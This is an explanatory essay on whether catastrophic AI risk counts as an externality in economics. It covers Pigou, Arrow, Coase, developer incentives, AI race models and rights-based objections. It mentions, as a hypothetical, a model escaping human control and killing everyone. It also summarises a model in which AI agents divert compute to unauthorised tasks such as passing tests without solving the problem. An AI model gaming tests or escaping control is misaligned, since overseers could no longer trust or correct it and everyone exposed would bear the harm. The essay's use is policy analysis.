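# Is catastrophic AI risk an externality?

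## What economists mean by an externality

An externality is an effect of one party's activity on another's welfare that no price or agreement covers. The usual textbook example is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. The factory pays for its coal but not for the damage to the washing, so it burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for both. Much of the economic case for environmental regulation rests on this idea, and many writers on artificial intelligence use it to describe the risk that an AI system might cause a disaster.

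Suppose a firm is about to train a new AI model. Its staff expect the model to be very valuable, but they also think there is a small chance, say one in a thousand, that it would escape human control and kill everyone. The firm collects the revenue if things go well, but if they go badly, some eight billion people die, most of whom never bought anything from the firm or agreed to anything it did.

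Catastrophic AI risk looks like smoke on an enormous scale, but whether it is also an externality depends on the definition, which economists have never quite settled. In *Learning from the debate on externalities*, the philosopher of economics Maurice Lagueux lists eight ways eminent economists have characterised externalities, from missing property rights to free riding, and they are far from equivalent. Three definitions matter most here.

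### Pigou, Arrow, and Buchanan and Stubblebine

The idea of an externality, though not the word, goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. His book *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society as a whole. The two differ when someone providing a paid service to one person incidentally helps or harms others, and there is no way to collect payment from those helped or obtain compensation for those harmed. Pigou's examples of harm include factory smoke, rabbits that overrun the next estate, and the extra police and prisons that the drink trade makes necessary. He also applied the idea to much larger harms. If a foreign investment led indirectly to a war, he wanted the cost of the war deducted from the return on the investment.

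Under this definition, whether a harm is an externality depends on whether anyone can enforce compensation for it. Extinction caused by an AI firm would be about as clear a case of an externality as there could be, because nobody would be left to bring a claim.

By the 1950s, according to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), economists were mainly asking the more abstract question of when competitive markets are efficient, and they treated externalities as one of several obstacles. Medema dates the word's first appearance in print to 1957. The standard of efficiency came from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one person prefers to the status quo and nobody considers worse, and a state is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible.

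The central result is the first welfare theorem: if markets are universal, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient (Arrow 1969, *The Organization of Economic Activity*). In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given, households buy the bundle they like best within their budgets, firms maximise profit, and all these plans can be carried out together. Universal markets are a demanding assumption. They require that a person's welfare depends only on what that person bought at the going prices, and that what a firm can produce does not depend on what others do. Smoke breaks the assumption, because the neighbour's welfare depends on coal that somebody else bought.

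Arrow mends the theorem by treating each person's experience of somebody else's consumption as a separate commodity with its own price. This also explains the definition, since an externality is, for Arrow, a missing market. Suppose a sack of coal is worth 50 to the household that burns it, and each of two neighbours would give 10 to be spared the smoke. In Arrow's enlarged economy, burning the sack produces three outputs, priced at 50, minus 10 and minus 10, so it is efficient only if the coal costs 30 or less. In the actual economy, the two markets for the neighbours' exposure to smoke do not exist, and the household burns the sack at any price up to 50.

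Arrow gives two reasons why the market would be missing. First, a seller must be able to withhold the good from people who do not pay, and nobody can supply clean air to one resident of a street but not to the next. Second, each of these commodities has exactly one buyer and one seller, so competition cannot set its price. The first problem also applies to the AI firm, because a precaution that prevents human extinction protects people whether or not they paid for it.

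Arrow counted externalities as only one kind of missing market. Markets are also missing for many kinds of risk and for most transactions with the future. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, criticizes Arrow for never saying what distinguishes an externality from other missing markets. The distinction hardly matters for smoke, but the AI firm's gamble is harder to classify because it is at once an unpriced effect on bystanders, a risk that nobody trades, and a transaction with the future.

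The third definition is narrower. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, called any such effect an externality but thought only some of them mattered for policy. As Marciano (2010) explains in *Why markets do not fail*, they called an externality "Pareto-relevant" when the extent of the activity could be changed so that the affected party gains and the acting party does not lose. If no such change is possible, the effect is real but there is nothing to fix. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem gives the example of a gardener whose flowers delight a neighbour. The neighbour would pay $20 for more flowers, but the gardener has already planted so many that $20 would not produce one more. The neighbour's pleasure is still an externality, but a payment would only move money from one person to the other.

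Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that finding an external effect does not by itself make a case for intervention. They also conceded, as Berta notes, that most economists use "externality" to mean only the Pareto-relevant kind.

### Which effects count

Economists don't count effects that work only through prices as genuine externalities. Pigou discussed the example of town councils that delayed electric lighting to protect their gas works. Suppose the gas works sell 1,000 units at 10 each, and competition from electricity forces the price down to 8. The gas works lose 2,000, and the households that buy the gas gain 2,000. Nothing has been used up or destroyed, so Pigou refused to count the loss as a social cost. According to Lagueux, economists generalised this argument in a debate that ran from the 1920s to the 1940s, labelled such effects "pecuniary", and removed them from the list of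 genuine externalities.

The exclusion separates two complaints about AI that people often conflate. If a model undercuts a translator and their fees collapse, the translator suffers a real and perhaps ruinous loss. But on every page the translator still sells, the customer saves what the translator loses. That may be a good reason to worry about distribution, but it is not an externality in this sense. The exclusion does not cover a model that kills the translator, because no customer receives a gain that offsets the death.

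Economists also disagree about whether the effect has to be unintended. Arrow's mathematics requires only that one person's conduct affect another person's welfare. E. J. Mishan, who wrote on the subject in the 1960s and 1970s, thought this was far too broad. Berta quotes Mishan's examples of pouring acid into the stream that feeds a whiskey distillery and slowly poisoning one's mother-in-law. Both affect somebody's welfare outside any market, but people wouldn't call either one a spillover. William Baumol and Wallace Oates added a similar condition, that the acting party chooses the level of the activity without particular attention to its effect on the victim.

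Berta seems right that harm a firm foresees can still be incidental, because the harm is not the firm's aim. A firm may know exactly what a dirty process does to the river and still choose it because it is cheap. The AI firm is in the same position, since it has estimated the chance of killing everyone and is going ahead for the revenue. Using a model to kill people on purpose would fall outside Mishan's definition but inside Arrow's.

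In the standard models, the victim of an externality takes the harm as given, much as a shopper takes prices as given, and Berta suggests the term "externality taker". Some of Arrow's students counted barter as an externality because what I get in a swap depends on what you will part with, but Berta objects that I can always refuse to swap. Some victims have partial control over the harm. A farmer whose crops suffer from a neighbour's cattle can put up a fence, and a person who hates smoke can sometimes move. But nobody can move away from human extinction, so the people whom the AI firm endangers are externality takers in the full sense.

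### Charging for the harm

Pigou's main remedy was for the state to tax activities that do uncompensated harm and subsidise those that do uncompensated good. Economists now call a tax or fee equal to the external cost a Pigouvian charge. The label became common only in the 1970s, according to Banzhaf's *A History of Pricing Pollution* (2020). Before that, economists who worked on water pollution wrote of "effluent charges" and seldom cited Pigou.

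A factory sells its product at 40 a unit. When output is *q*, one more unit costs the factory 10 + *q* to make, and every unit does 10 of damage to the neighbours, which is the externality. With no charge for the damage, the factory expands until 10 + *q* = 40, which gives an output of 30. Counting the damage, the condition is 20 + *q* = 40, and the right output is 20. A charge of 10 a unit raises the factory's own cost to 20 + *q*, so it cuts output to 20. This internalises the cost, meaning that the party causing the harm now bears its cost in its own decisions.

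The charge reduces the damage from 300 to 200 but does not eliminate it, because the first 20 units are worth more than they cost even with the damage included. The example also illustrates Buchanan and Stubblebine's distinction. The thirtieth unit earns the factory nothing and costs the neighbours 10, so both sides would gain if the neighbours paid the factory a small amount not to make it. The twentieth earns the factory 10 and costs the neighbours 10, so no payment could make both sides better off.

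The charge alone is not a Pareto improvement either, because the factory's profit drops from 450 to 200. The neighbours gain 100 and the treasury gains 200, so the total gain of 300 exceeds the factory's loss by 50. Approving the charge requires a weaker standard, the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes this test if the gainers *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Here, the treasury could hand back its 200 and the neighbours could add 60, which would leave the factory and the neighbours better off than at the start and the treasury no worse off. Most cost-benefit analysis relies on this test, which becomes uncomfortable when the compensation is only hypothetical and the losers stand to lose their lives.

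Pigou did not think taxes were always enough. Where the effects of many people's choices are hard to separate, as when a town grows, he wanted an authority with the power to control building directly.

### Bargaining over the harm

The best-known challenge to Pigou came from Ronald Coase, then at the University of Virginia. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) starts from the claim that harm is reciprocal. In an English case of 1879, a confectioner had run noisy machinery in the same place for decades when a doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen wall. The doctor found that the noise made it impossible to listen to patients' chests, and won an injunction. Coase pointed out that, although most people see the confectioner as harming the doctor, the injunction also harms the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict had the doctor built somewhere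 else. On this view, the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Medema thinks this may be the most controversial idea in the article.

Coase went on to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, the court's ruling would not affect whether the machinery ran. In a simpler example, a factory gains 100 by polluting, and a laundry loses 150 from the pollution. If the laundry holds the right to clean air, the factory would have to offer at least 150 for permission to pollute. Permission is worth only 100 to the factory, so the pollution stops. If the factory holds the right to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, 125 to stop. The factory prefers 125 to 100, and the laundry prefers losing 125 to losing 150, so the pollution again stops. Who holds the right therefore affects who would have to pay, but not whether the factory pollutes.

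Economists call this private agreement Coasean bargaining, and the general claim the Coase theorem. Medema counts dozens of inconsistent versions of the theorem and offers a two-part version that holds as a matter of logic. If the parties are rational and there are no bargaining costs, the outcome will be efficient whoever starts with the right. For the outcome to be the same whoever starts with the right, it must also be true, roughly, that people's wealth does not change how much they value the harm relative to money, or limit the value they can express.

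The extra condition can change the outcome. Suppose the laundry can raise only 80. If it holds the right, the pollution still stops. If the factory holds the right, the laundry cannot pay the 100 that polluting is worth to the factory, so the smoke continues. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, given what each side has to bargain with, but only the first gives the laundry clean air. This limit is likely to matter when a person's life is at stake and the person must find the money to buy safety.

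Coase spent about two thirds of his article on what happens when coordination is costly, so it would be unfair to say he thought the real world was frictionless. Medema reads the bargaining result as a deliberate fiction, meant to show that Pigou's taxes would be unnecessary in the theorists' idealised world.

### Extinction, and some invented numbers

The harms from smoke, cattle and confectionery leave the economy intact. A large AI disaster might or might not, and the word "catastrophic" covers both possibilities. If somebody used a model to make a pathogen that killed ten million people, the harm would be catastrophic by any standard, but survivors could still sue, governments could still levy a tax, and market prices would still help in estimating the loss. An existential catastrophe, which is what the firm at the start of this section is risking, is human extinction or an equally permanent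 loss of humanity's prospects. After an extinction there is no one to sue, tax or compensate, so any charge has to be imposed beforehand and based on a probability.

Some invented figures, which are not estimates, illustrate the firm's position. The world holds 8.2 billion people. The value of a statistical life is $1 million, which means that people will pay $1,000 each to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death ($1,000 divided by 1/1,000 is $1 million). The model is worth $100 trillion to the world, of which the firm captures $10 trillion and customers and everyone else receive the rest.

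At $1 million a head, the loss of everyone alive comes to $8,200 trillion. That multiplication assumes that the rate people pay for small cuts in their own risk still applies when everybody dies together, which is a large assumption. It also counts nobody who is not yet born. Granting it for now, the expected loss depends on the chance of extinction:

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Loss per person | Would a firm charged the full loss build? | Kaldor–Hicks test |
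|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 | Yes | Passes |
| 1% | $82 trillion | $10,000 | No | Passes |
| 2% | $164 trillion | $20,000 | No | Fails |

The externality is plainest when a firm pays nothing for the risk and gives no thought to its own staff's lives, because it then builds in all three rows. In the middle row, where the risk is 1%, the expected benefit to the world exceeds the expected harm. A firm facing the full charge would still stop, because it compares $82 trillion of harm with the $10 trillion it can capture rather than the $100 trillion the model is worth. The charge alone leads to the right decision when the risk is below about 0.12% or above about 1.2%. Between those levels, it blocks a project that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, unless someone also pays the firm for the benefits it provides to others, much as Pigou's subsidies were meant to do.

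Passing that test does not mean anyone receives compensation. At a 1% chance, each person would need $10,000 to be no worse off by their own valuation. But the firm's entire $10 trillion comes to about $1,220 per person.

Buchanan and Stubblebine's definition divides the same case differently. At a 1% risk, the people exposed would together pay up to $82 trillion to stop the project, but stopping it costs $100 trillion, so no bargain to stop it is possible. Now suppose that $1 trillion of extra testing would halve the risk, which would be worth $41 trillion to the people exposed. The firm has no financial reason to do the testing, but any payment between $1 trillion and $41 trillion would leave both sides better off. The half of the risk that testing would remove is therefore Pareto-relevant. If no further precaution is worth its cost, the remaining 0.5% risk is not Pareto-relevant, and an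 economist who applied the definition strictly would find nothing left to correct.

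## Whether the risk is external when developers would suffer it too

The running example assumed that the AI firm paid nothing for the risk it created and gave no thought to its own staff's lives. The second assumption is hard to believe. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, the firm's founder, engineers and investors would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. That already gives them a strong reason to be careful, and may leave little for a tax to correct.

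How much that reason is worth depends on what the developers stand to gain, and on whether holding back would make them any safer.

### An ordinary externality of extreme size

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, argued in a May 2026 lecture that economists should treat extinction as part of their subject. The Australian Treasury published it as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Each extra unit of mitigation, meaning any effort that lowers the chance of extinction, has a marginal social benefit, the gain to everyone, and a marginal private benefit, the gain to whoever pays for it. Leigh's central claim is that the social benefit exceeds the private one. People decide how much to spend based on the private benefit, so they spend too little. One case is the extra testing that the firm in the running example had no financial reason to do.

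Some of Leigh's explanations for the gap apply to any threat to the species. When one country pays for safer laboratories, every country benefits, so each has reason to hope that another will pay. Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters, and people not yet born cannot bargain or sue.

Leigh's framework offers another explanation, specific to technology, in which the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defensive capacity. For AI, capability includes more powerful and more autonomous models, better tools for cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Defence includes testing, monitoring, research on making systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and institutions willing to delay a launch. A firm can sell additional capability, but much of the value of additional defence goes to rivals and the public. Capability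 therefore tends to outgrow defence, even if nobody wants a more dangerous world. Leigh objects to this mix of innovation, not to innovation in general, and says that firms and states "bear only a fraction of the downside".

*Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* (NickGabs, 2022) makes the same point about a single developer. A company that built a safe and very capable AI would probably keep much of the gain, at least for a while, but would suffer only a small part of the harm if the AI turned out to be unsafe.

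People who normally trust markets can also reach this conclusion by comparing AI risk with a series of problems that are increasingly hard to fix. The confectioner and the doctor in Coase's example could have settled their quarrel privately, or one of them could have moved. When factory smoke covers a whole city, no factory can strike a deal with every resident, but a government can set limits, and the governments of most rich cities have done so fairly well. Greenhouse gases cross borders, so governments have to agree with one another, which is harder. If the harm is also decades away, politicians who will be out of office by then have little reason to act. And if experts disagree about whether there will be any harm, even a conscientious government may not know what to do. AI risk has all these features, and the immediate rewards for building AI are enormous.

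Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that slows down expects to lose business to one that doesn't, and an engineer who resigns expects the firm to hire someone almost as good. The industry could therefore carry on even if everyone in it recognised the danger and was willing to give up a good deal of money to reduce it. The argument is weaker for chief executives, who control far more than their own labour. It also leads to letting AI firms collude to slow down, which is an odd remedy for an admirer of markets. Each member of such a cartel would gain by cheating, and a cartel that held together might become dangerously powerful.

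Markets supply some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other firms that build products on it. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to collect the higher fee. Competition among the firms that use the model generally leads to more safety investment. Profit and safety therefore don't always conflict, but this incentive depends on buyers benefiting from the safety they pay for. A bank that pays extra for a model that leaks less data will suffer fewer leaks, but paying extra for a model that is less likely to kill everyone makes the bank hardly any safer, because a model from another bank's supplier could still kill everyone.

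### The objection that developers share the danger

Critics of the externality diagnosis accept that AI has external effects, but say that every technology does and that AI's are unusual mainly for their size. An existential catastrophe would kill the developers too, so it is unclear why fully rational developers who knew all the relevant facts would race towards it. On this view, the main problem is ignorance, because the effects of using AI everywhere for decades are hard to predict. Developers may act unwisely without having any incentive to act irresponsibly, in which case they need information more than penalties.

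The speed at which companies are building AI does not refute this. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes the fact that people are racing from whether racing is in their interest. Grace imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. An observer could infer from the hurry what the citizens believe about the horses, but not what is inside them.

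The two diagnoses have different remedies. If developers know the risk and impose it on others because doing so is profitable, more research into the risk won't stop them. The standard remedy is a Pigouvian charge, or regulation with a similar effect. If developers don't know the risk, a charge is less useful, because the officials who set it are probably no better informed. It makes more sense to pay for testing and forecasting, and to release systems slowly enough for people to learn from them.

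In practice, the externality and firms' ignorance of the danger make each other worse. What one firm learns about the danger is useful to all its rivals, so no firm has much reason to pay for the research, and some of the ignorance therefore results from an externality. Each firm also knows more than anyone else about its own tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. Because a firm earns money by launching, it is poorly placed to be the only judge of its own tests.

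A common reply to the objection is that polluters also suffer from their own pollution. An oil company's shareholders bear part of the damage from its carbon emissions, but this isn't taken to mean that the company will cut them enough on its own. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, the emitter's share is about two millionths of a cent.

The reply is right that an effect on other people is still external when the person responsible suffers it too. Its argument about incentives is less convincing, because a founder who risks extinction risks their own death, while an emitter's own share of the harm is two millionths of a cent, which is too little to notice.

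Carbon emitters also differ from the founder in that each has almost no influence on the outcome. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) builds this feature into a model of an economy in which many small, identical firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it credit, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

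Every owner in Pinter's model is exposed to that loss and allows for it when deciding how much to invest. But each owner takes the probability of the loss as given, because one small firm barely affects it. Exposure therefore reduces what owners expect to earn without giving any of them a reason to make the loss less likely. Under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off.

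Pinter also constructs an example in which the conclusion reverses. Final production needs two sectors, software and consumer devices. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, and its price rises enough to draw the software firms' AI agents back to useful work, so total diversion falls. In this example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it applies to one sector and lowers it if it applies to the other, so a misplaced charge can do harm even if the externality is real.

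Unlike Pinter's small investors, the founder of a leading AI firm might affect the odds of a catastrophe, because only a few companies build the most capable models. The objection is strongest for a founder who could cause the catastrophe alone and prevent it by stopping.

### How much danger would stop a founder

Suppose the founder gains *G* if the project goes well, and loses a life they value at *V* if it goes badly. If *p* is the probability of extinction, a founder who cares only about themselves goes ahead when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pV*. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

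*p\** = *G* / (*G* + *V*)

A hypothetical founder might stand to gain $10 billion and value their own life at $100 billion, meaning they would pay $100 million to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. This founder would break even at a probability of death of 10/110, or about 9.1%.

Now count everyone. With the running example's gain of $100 trillion and loss of $8,200 trillion, the break-even probability is 100/8,300, or about 1.2%.

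| True chance of extinction | What a selfish founder who knows it does | What counting everyone recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Builds | Build |
| Between 1.2% and 9.1% | Builds | Stop |
| Above 9.1% | Stops | Stop |

When the risk is between 1.2% and 9.1%, the founder understands it perfectly and still makes the wrong decision for the world. At 5%, for example, the founder builds because the expected gain of $9.5 billion exceeds the expected loss of $5 billion. For the world, the expected gain is $95 trillion and the expected loss is $410 trillion. Better research would only confirm a risk that the founder is willing to take. This is an externality in the ordinary sense, and a charge could correct it.

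If the founder believes the risk is above 9.1%, fear for their own life would stop them even without a charge. But if the true risk is 15% and the founder thinks it is 3%, they build. In that case the ignorance diagnosis is right, because good evidence would be enough to change the decision.

The two limits differ because the founder's share of the gain differs from their share of the loss. The founder gets one ten-thousandth of the world's gain but bears only about one part in 82,000 of its loss, measured in dollars. If the shares were equal, the founder would stop at the right point without any charge, but that would require them to value their own life at $820 billion.

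The limit for the world could easily be lower than 1.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate when AI could bring either great abundance or extinction. If all the risk comes at the moment AI takes over, the planner tolerates a chance of extinction only below 0.28%. The founder's limit of 9.1% is more than thirty times the planner's.

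The founder's own limit is even more uncertain, because it depends entirely on the ratio of *G* to *V*. Someone who is already a billionaire may benefit very little from another $10 billion. If that money is worth only 1% as much to them as staying alive, their limit falls to about 1%, slightly stricter than the world's 1.2%. This is probably the best case for the objection, because even a selfish founder would then be careful enough without outside pressure.

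But money may not be the main attraction. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, points out that for an individual, superhuman AI could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. If a founder thinks success would be worth as much to them as the rest of their natural life, *G* equals *V*, and they will accept a risk of up to 50%. Power and a place in history could have a similar effect.

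Developers' statements about the risk are hard to reconcile with simple self-interest. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10 and 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." To accept a 10% chance of death for selfish reasons, a person has to value success at least one ninth as much as their life, and to accept a 25% chance, at least one third as much.

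The website's explanation is mostly psychological. Its writers think that people in the industry have grown used to extreme risks, that founders are naturally optimistic, and that many of them repeat the arguments about extinction without quite believing them. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The writers are committed critics of the industry and admit that they are guessing about other people's minds. Some of the statements they quote also concern catastrophes that the speaker might survive. But if they are even partly right, fear deters developers less, so their own exposure to the danger protects the rest of the world much less than the calculation suggests.

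Elon Musk gave a different reason in June 2025, when he said he had stopped holding back on AI because "it's happening whether I do it or not".

### When a rival would build it anyway

Musk's reason changes the calculation because staying out no longer protects the founder. Suppose that rivals would cause extinction with probability *r* even if the founder built nothing. The highest total risk the founder will accept then rises from *G*/(*G* + *V*) to (*G* + *rV*)/(*G* + *V*). With the same invented figures, a 5% risk from rivals raises this limit from 9.1% to 13.6%, and a 20% risk raises it to 27.3%. A founder who believes that joining would not change the total risk will join at any risk below 100%.

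Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this logic in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Two players, which could be firms or countries, compete to deploy AGI first. The chance that the system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, so both players would be safer if they waited. The first to deploy, called the leader, wins the prize, and in the simplest version the follower gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both players are ruined.

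Let *W* be the value of the prize, *s* the probability that the system is safe, *I* the leader's investment and *D* the cost of ruin to each player. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: *sW* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *s*)*D*

A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares these two lines. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *s*)*D*, appears in both, so it cancels when the player subtracts one from the other, leaving *sW* − *I*. Leading is better than following whenever the prize *W* exceeds *I*/*s*, however bad ruin would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

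It doesn't follow that launching is a good bet. The leader expects to come out ahead only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. A social planner, who adds up both players' payoffs, counts the cost of ruin twice and approves a launch only if the prize exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. Suppose that the system has a 90% chance of being safe and that the investment is $9 billion. The table compares the thresholds for two different costs of ruin:

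| How large the prize must be | Ruin costs each player $900 billion | Ruin costs each player $1,800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| For leading to beat following | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| For the leader to expect a gain | $110 billion | $210 billion |
| For a social planner to approve | $210 billion | $410 billion |

If the prize is worth $50 billion and ruin costs each player $900 billion, the leader expects to lose $54 billion and the follower $90 billion, so each player would rather lead. In the range between the first two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players launch even though they expect a loss. Doubling the cost of ruin doubles the width of this region but doesn't change the threshold for racing.

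The table also shows two separate failures. The competitors launch once the prize reaches $10 billion, whereas a player who refused to launch at an expected loss would wait until it reached $110 billion. The gap between that and the planner's $210 billion is the familiar externality, because the player ignores the cost of ruin to the other player. Tan's planner counts only the two competitors. A planner who also counted the billions of people outside the race would set a much higher threshold, and the competitors would still launch at $10 billion.

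The cancellation is a serious problem for the claim that informed, rational developers have no incentive to race. The players in Tan's model know the odds and take full account of the harm they would suffer, but they race because staying out does nothing to protect them. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace and survives. Only a first strike leads to nuclear war there, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

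The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player does not launch, the other will, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither launches. In the example with a $50 billion prize, each player would then get zero, which is better than losing $54 billion, so a player confident that the other would wait should wait too. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

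*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI first, and being first is worth more than being second. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost.

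Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of coming first, and if both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. The shared cost is 50. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −14 |
| Accelerate | 34 | 10 |

If the rival accelerates, the country bears the shared loss of 50 whatever it does. The loss is the same for both choices, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 24. If the rival holds back, the country can avoid the loss by holding back too, so accelerating is worse by 26. The outcome is therefore stable if both countries hold back or if both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. Economists call this a coordination game.

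If the shared loss were 10, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would do better by holding back together. The size of the catastrophe matters because, in this example, mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared loss exceeds 24. Even a loss that large doesn't bring restraint about. Abraham and her colleagues stress that each country also needs some way to verify that the other is holding back.

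*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same break-even formula to two sides that can each build superhuman AI or pause. Building while the other side pauses is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause, as long as each is sure the other will keep to it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* about a race between states, which they call a trust dilemma.

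Trust may be hard to establish. The same post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superhuman AI would be extremely unstable, because a few months' lead could be decisive and each side would fear that the other was about to break away. If a side thinks its rival is likely to cheat, the harm from a catastrophe starts to cancel out of its decision again. With the payoffs in the table, a country should accelerate once it thinks there is more than about a 52% chance that its rival will. Reliable inspection could lower its estimate of that chance. So the practical disagreement is largely about what each side can observe, which is a problem of ignorance about the rival's plans as well as the technology.

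The expected costs of ruin also no longer cancel out if a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The difference gives it a reason to go first. In the earlier example, suppose that a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%. With ruin costing $900 billion, going first appears to save the player $45 billion in expected losses, five times the cost of the investment, so it would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this saving the saviour premium. It grows with the cost of ruin, so the players most frightened of a catastrophe may be the keenest to race. A player who thinks its rival is safer has a reason to stand aside. But both players can think they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

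A second country joining the race may also add to the danger. Abraham and her colleagues assume that one country's acceleration is enough to cause the entire shared loss, which they list as a limitation of their model. Suppose the loss is 50 when one country accelerates and 80 when both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get −20 by joining the race and −14 by holding back, so it should hold back. Adding more players, or making ruin worse for some than for others, would not have this effect, because the shared loss still cancels out as long as each player expects the same loss whether it leads or follows.

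Governments could also change the payoffs. In Tan's model, sharing the prize makes coming second less frightening. In the example above, giving the follower about 48% of the prize raises the racing threshold from $10 billion to the planner's $210 billion, and an even split removes the incentive to race. Governments could also charge only the player who deploys an unsafe system. This charge no longer cancels out, because the follower doesn't pay it. To match the planner's threshold, it has to equal twice the cost of ruin to each player. Tan would require the leader to put up the money before launching, but concedes that no company or state could afford it if the ruin is global.

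## The view that endangering people is a wrong, not an unpriced cost

A firm that can afford a charge for endangering people may still go ahead. Some philosophers think people have a claim not to be exposed to a risk of death without their agreement, and that a firm that ignores this claim wrongs them even if it pays the charge. On this view, calling the exposure an unpriced cost misses what is wrong with it, just as it would miss what is wrong with kidnapping to object that the kidnapper doesn't pay for the victim's time. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a legal version of this position and treats the danger of extinction from AI as a matter of the human right to life.

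### The taxi driver who asks

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi carrying you and two members of your family. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

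Häggström sees three differences between the cases and thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are also far larger with AI, since GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes, and a disaster could kill eight billion people instead of four. Finally, the taxi driver at least asks, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives the release might endanger.

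The lack of an estimate strengthens the duty only if developers have to prove that their models are safe, as Häggström believes they do. It is less clear that the difference in stakes strengthens it, because the benefits grow along with the harm. In the running example, the model is worth about $11,000 to the average person outside the firm, and a 1% risk of death costs that person $10,000. Five minutes are worth a couple of dollars, so the taxi passengers get a much worse deal. But the failure to ask matters on the rights view however good the deal is.

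It is harder to say what asking would involve. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If every person on Earth could refuse a new technology, one refusal would stop it, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would then halt. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Without that consent, and without meaningful guarantees that the systems won't kill everyone, Häggström considers the companies' race to build more powerful AI morally impermissible. But a vote would protect people less than the taxi driver's question does, because outvoted citizens would still face a risk they had refused, and people in countries that held no vote would face it without being asked.

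OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no catastrophe followed. On the rights view, the release may still have been wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a person whose friend plays Russian roulette on them while they sleep. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out, but most people would say the friend has wronged them. Maheshwari and Nyholm see a similar complaint among residents of Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother objected that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test".

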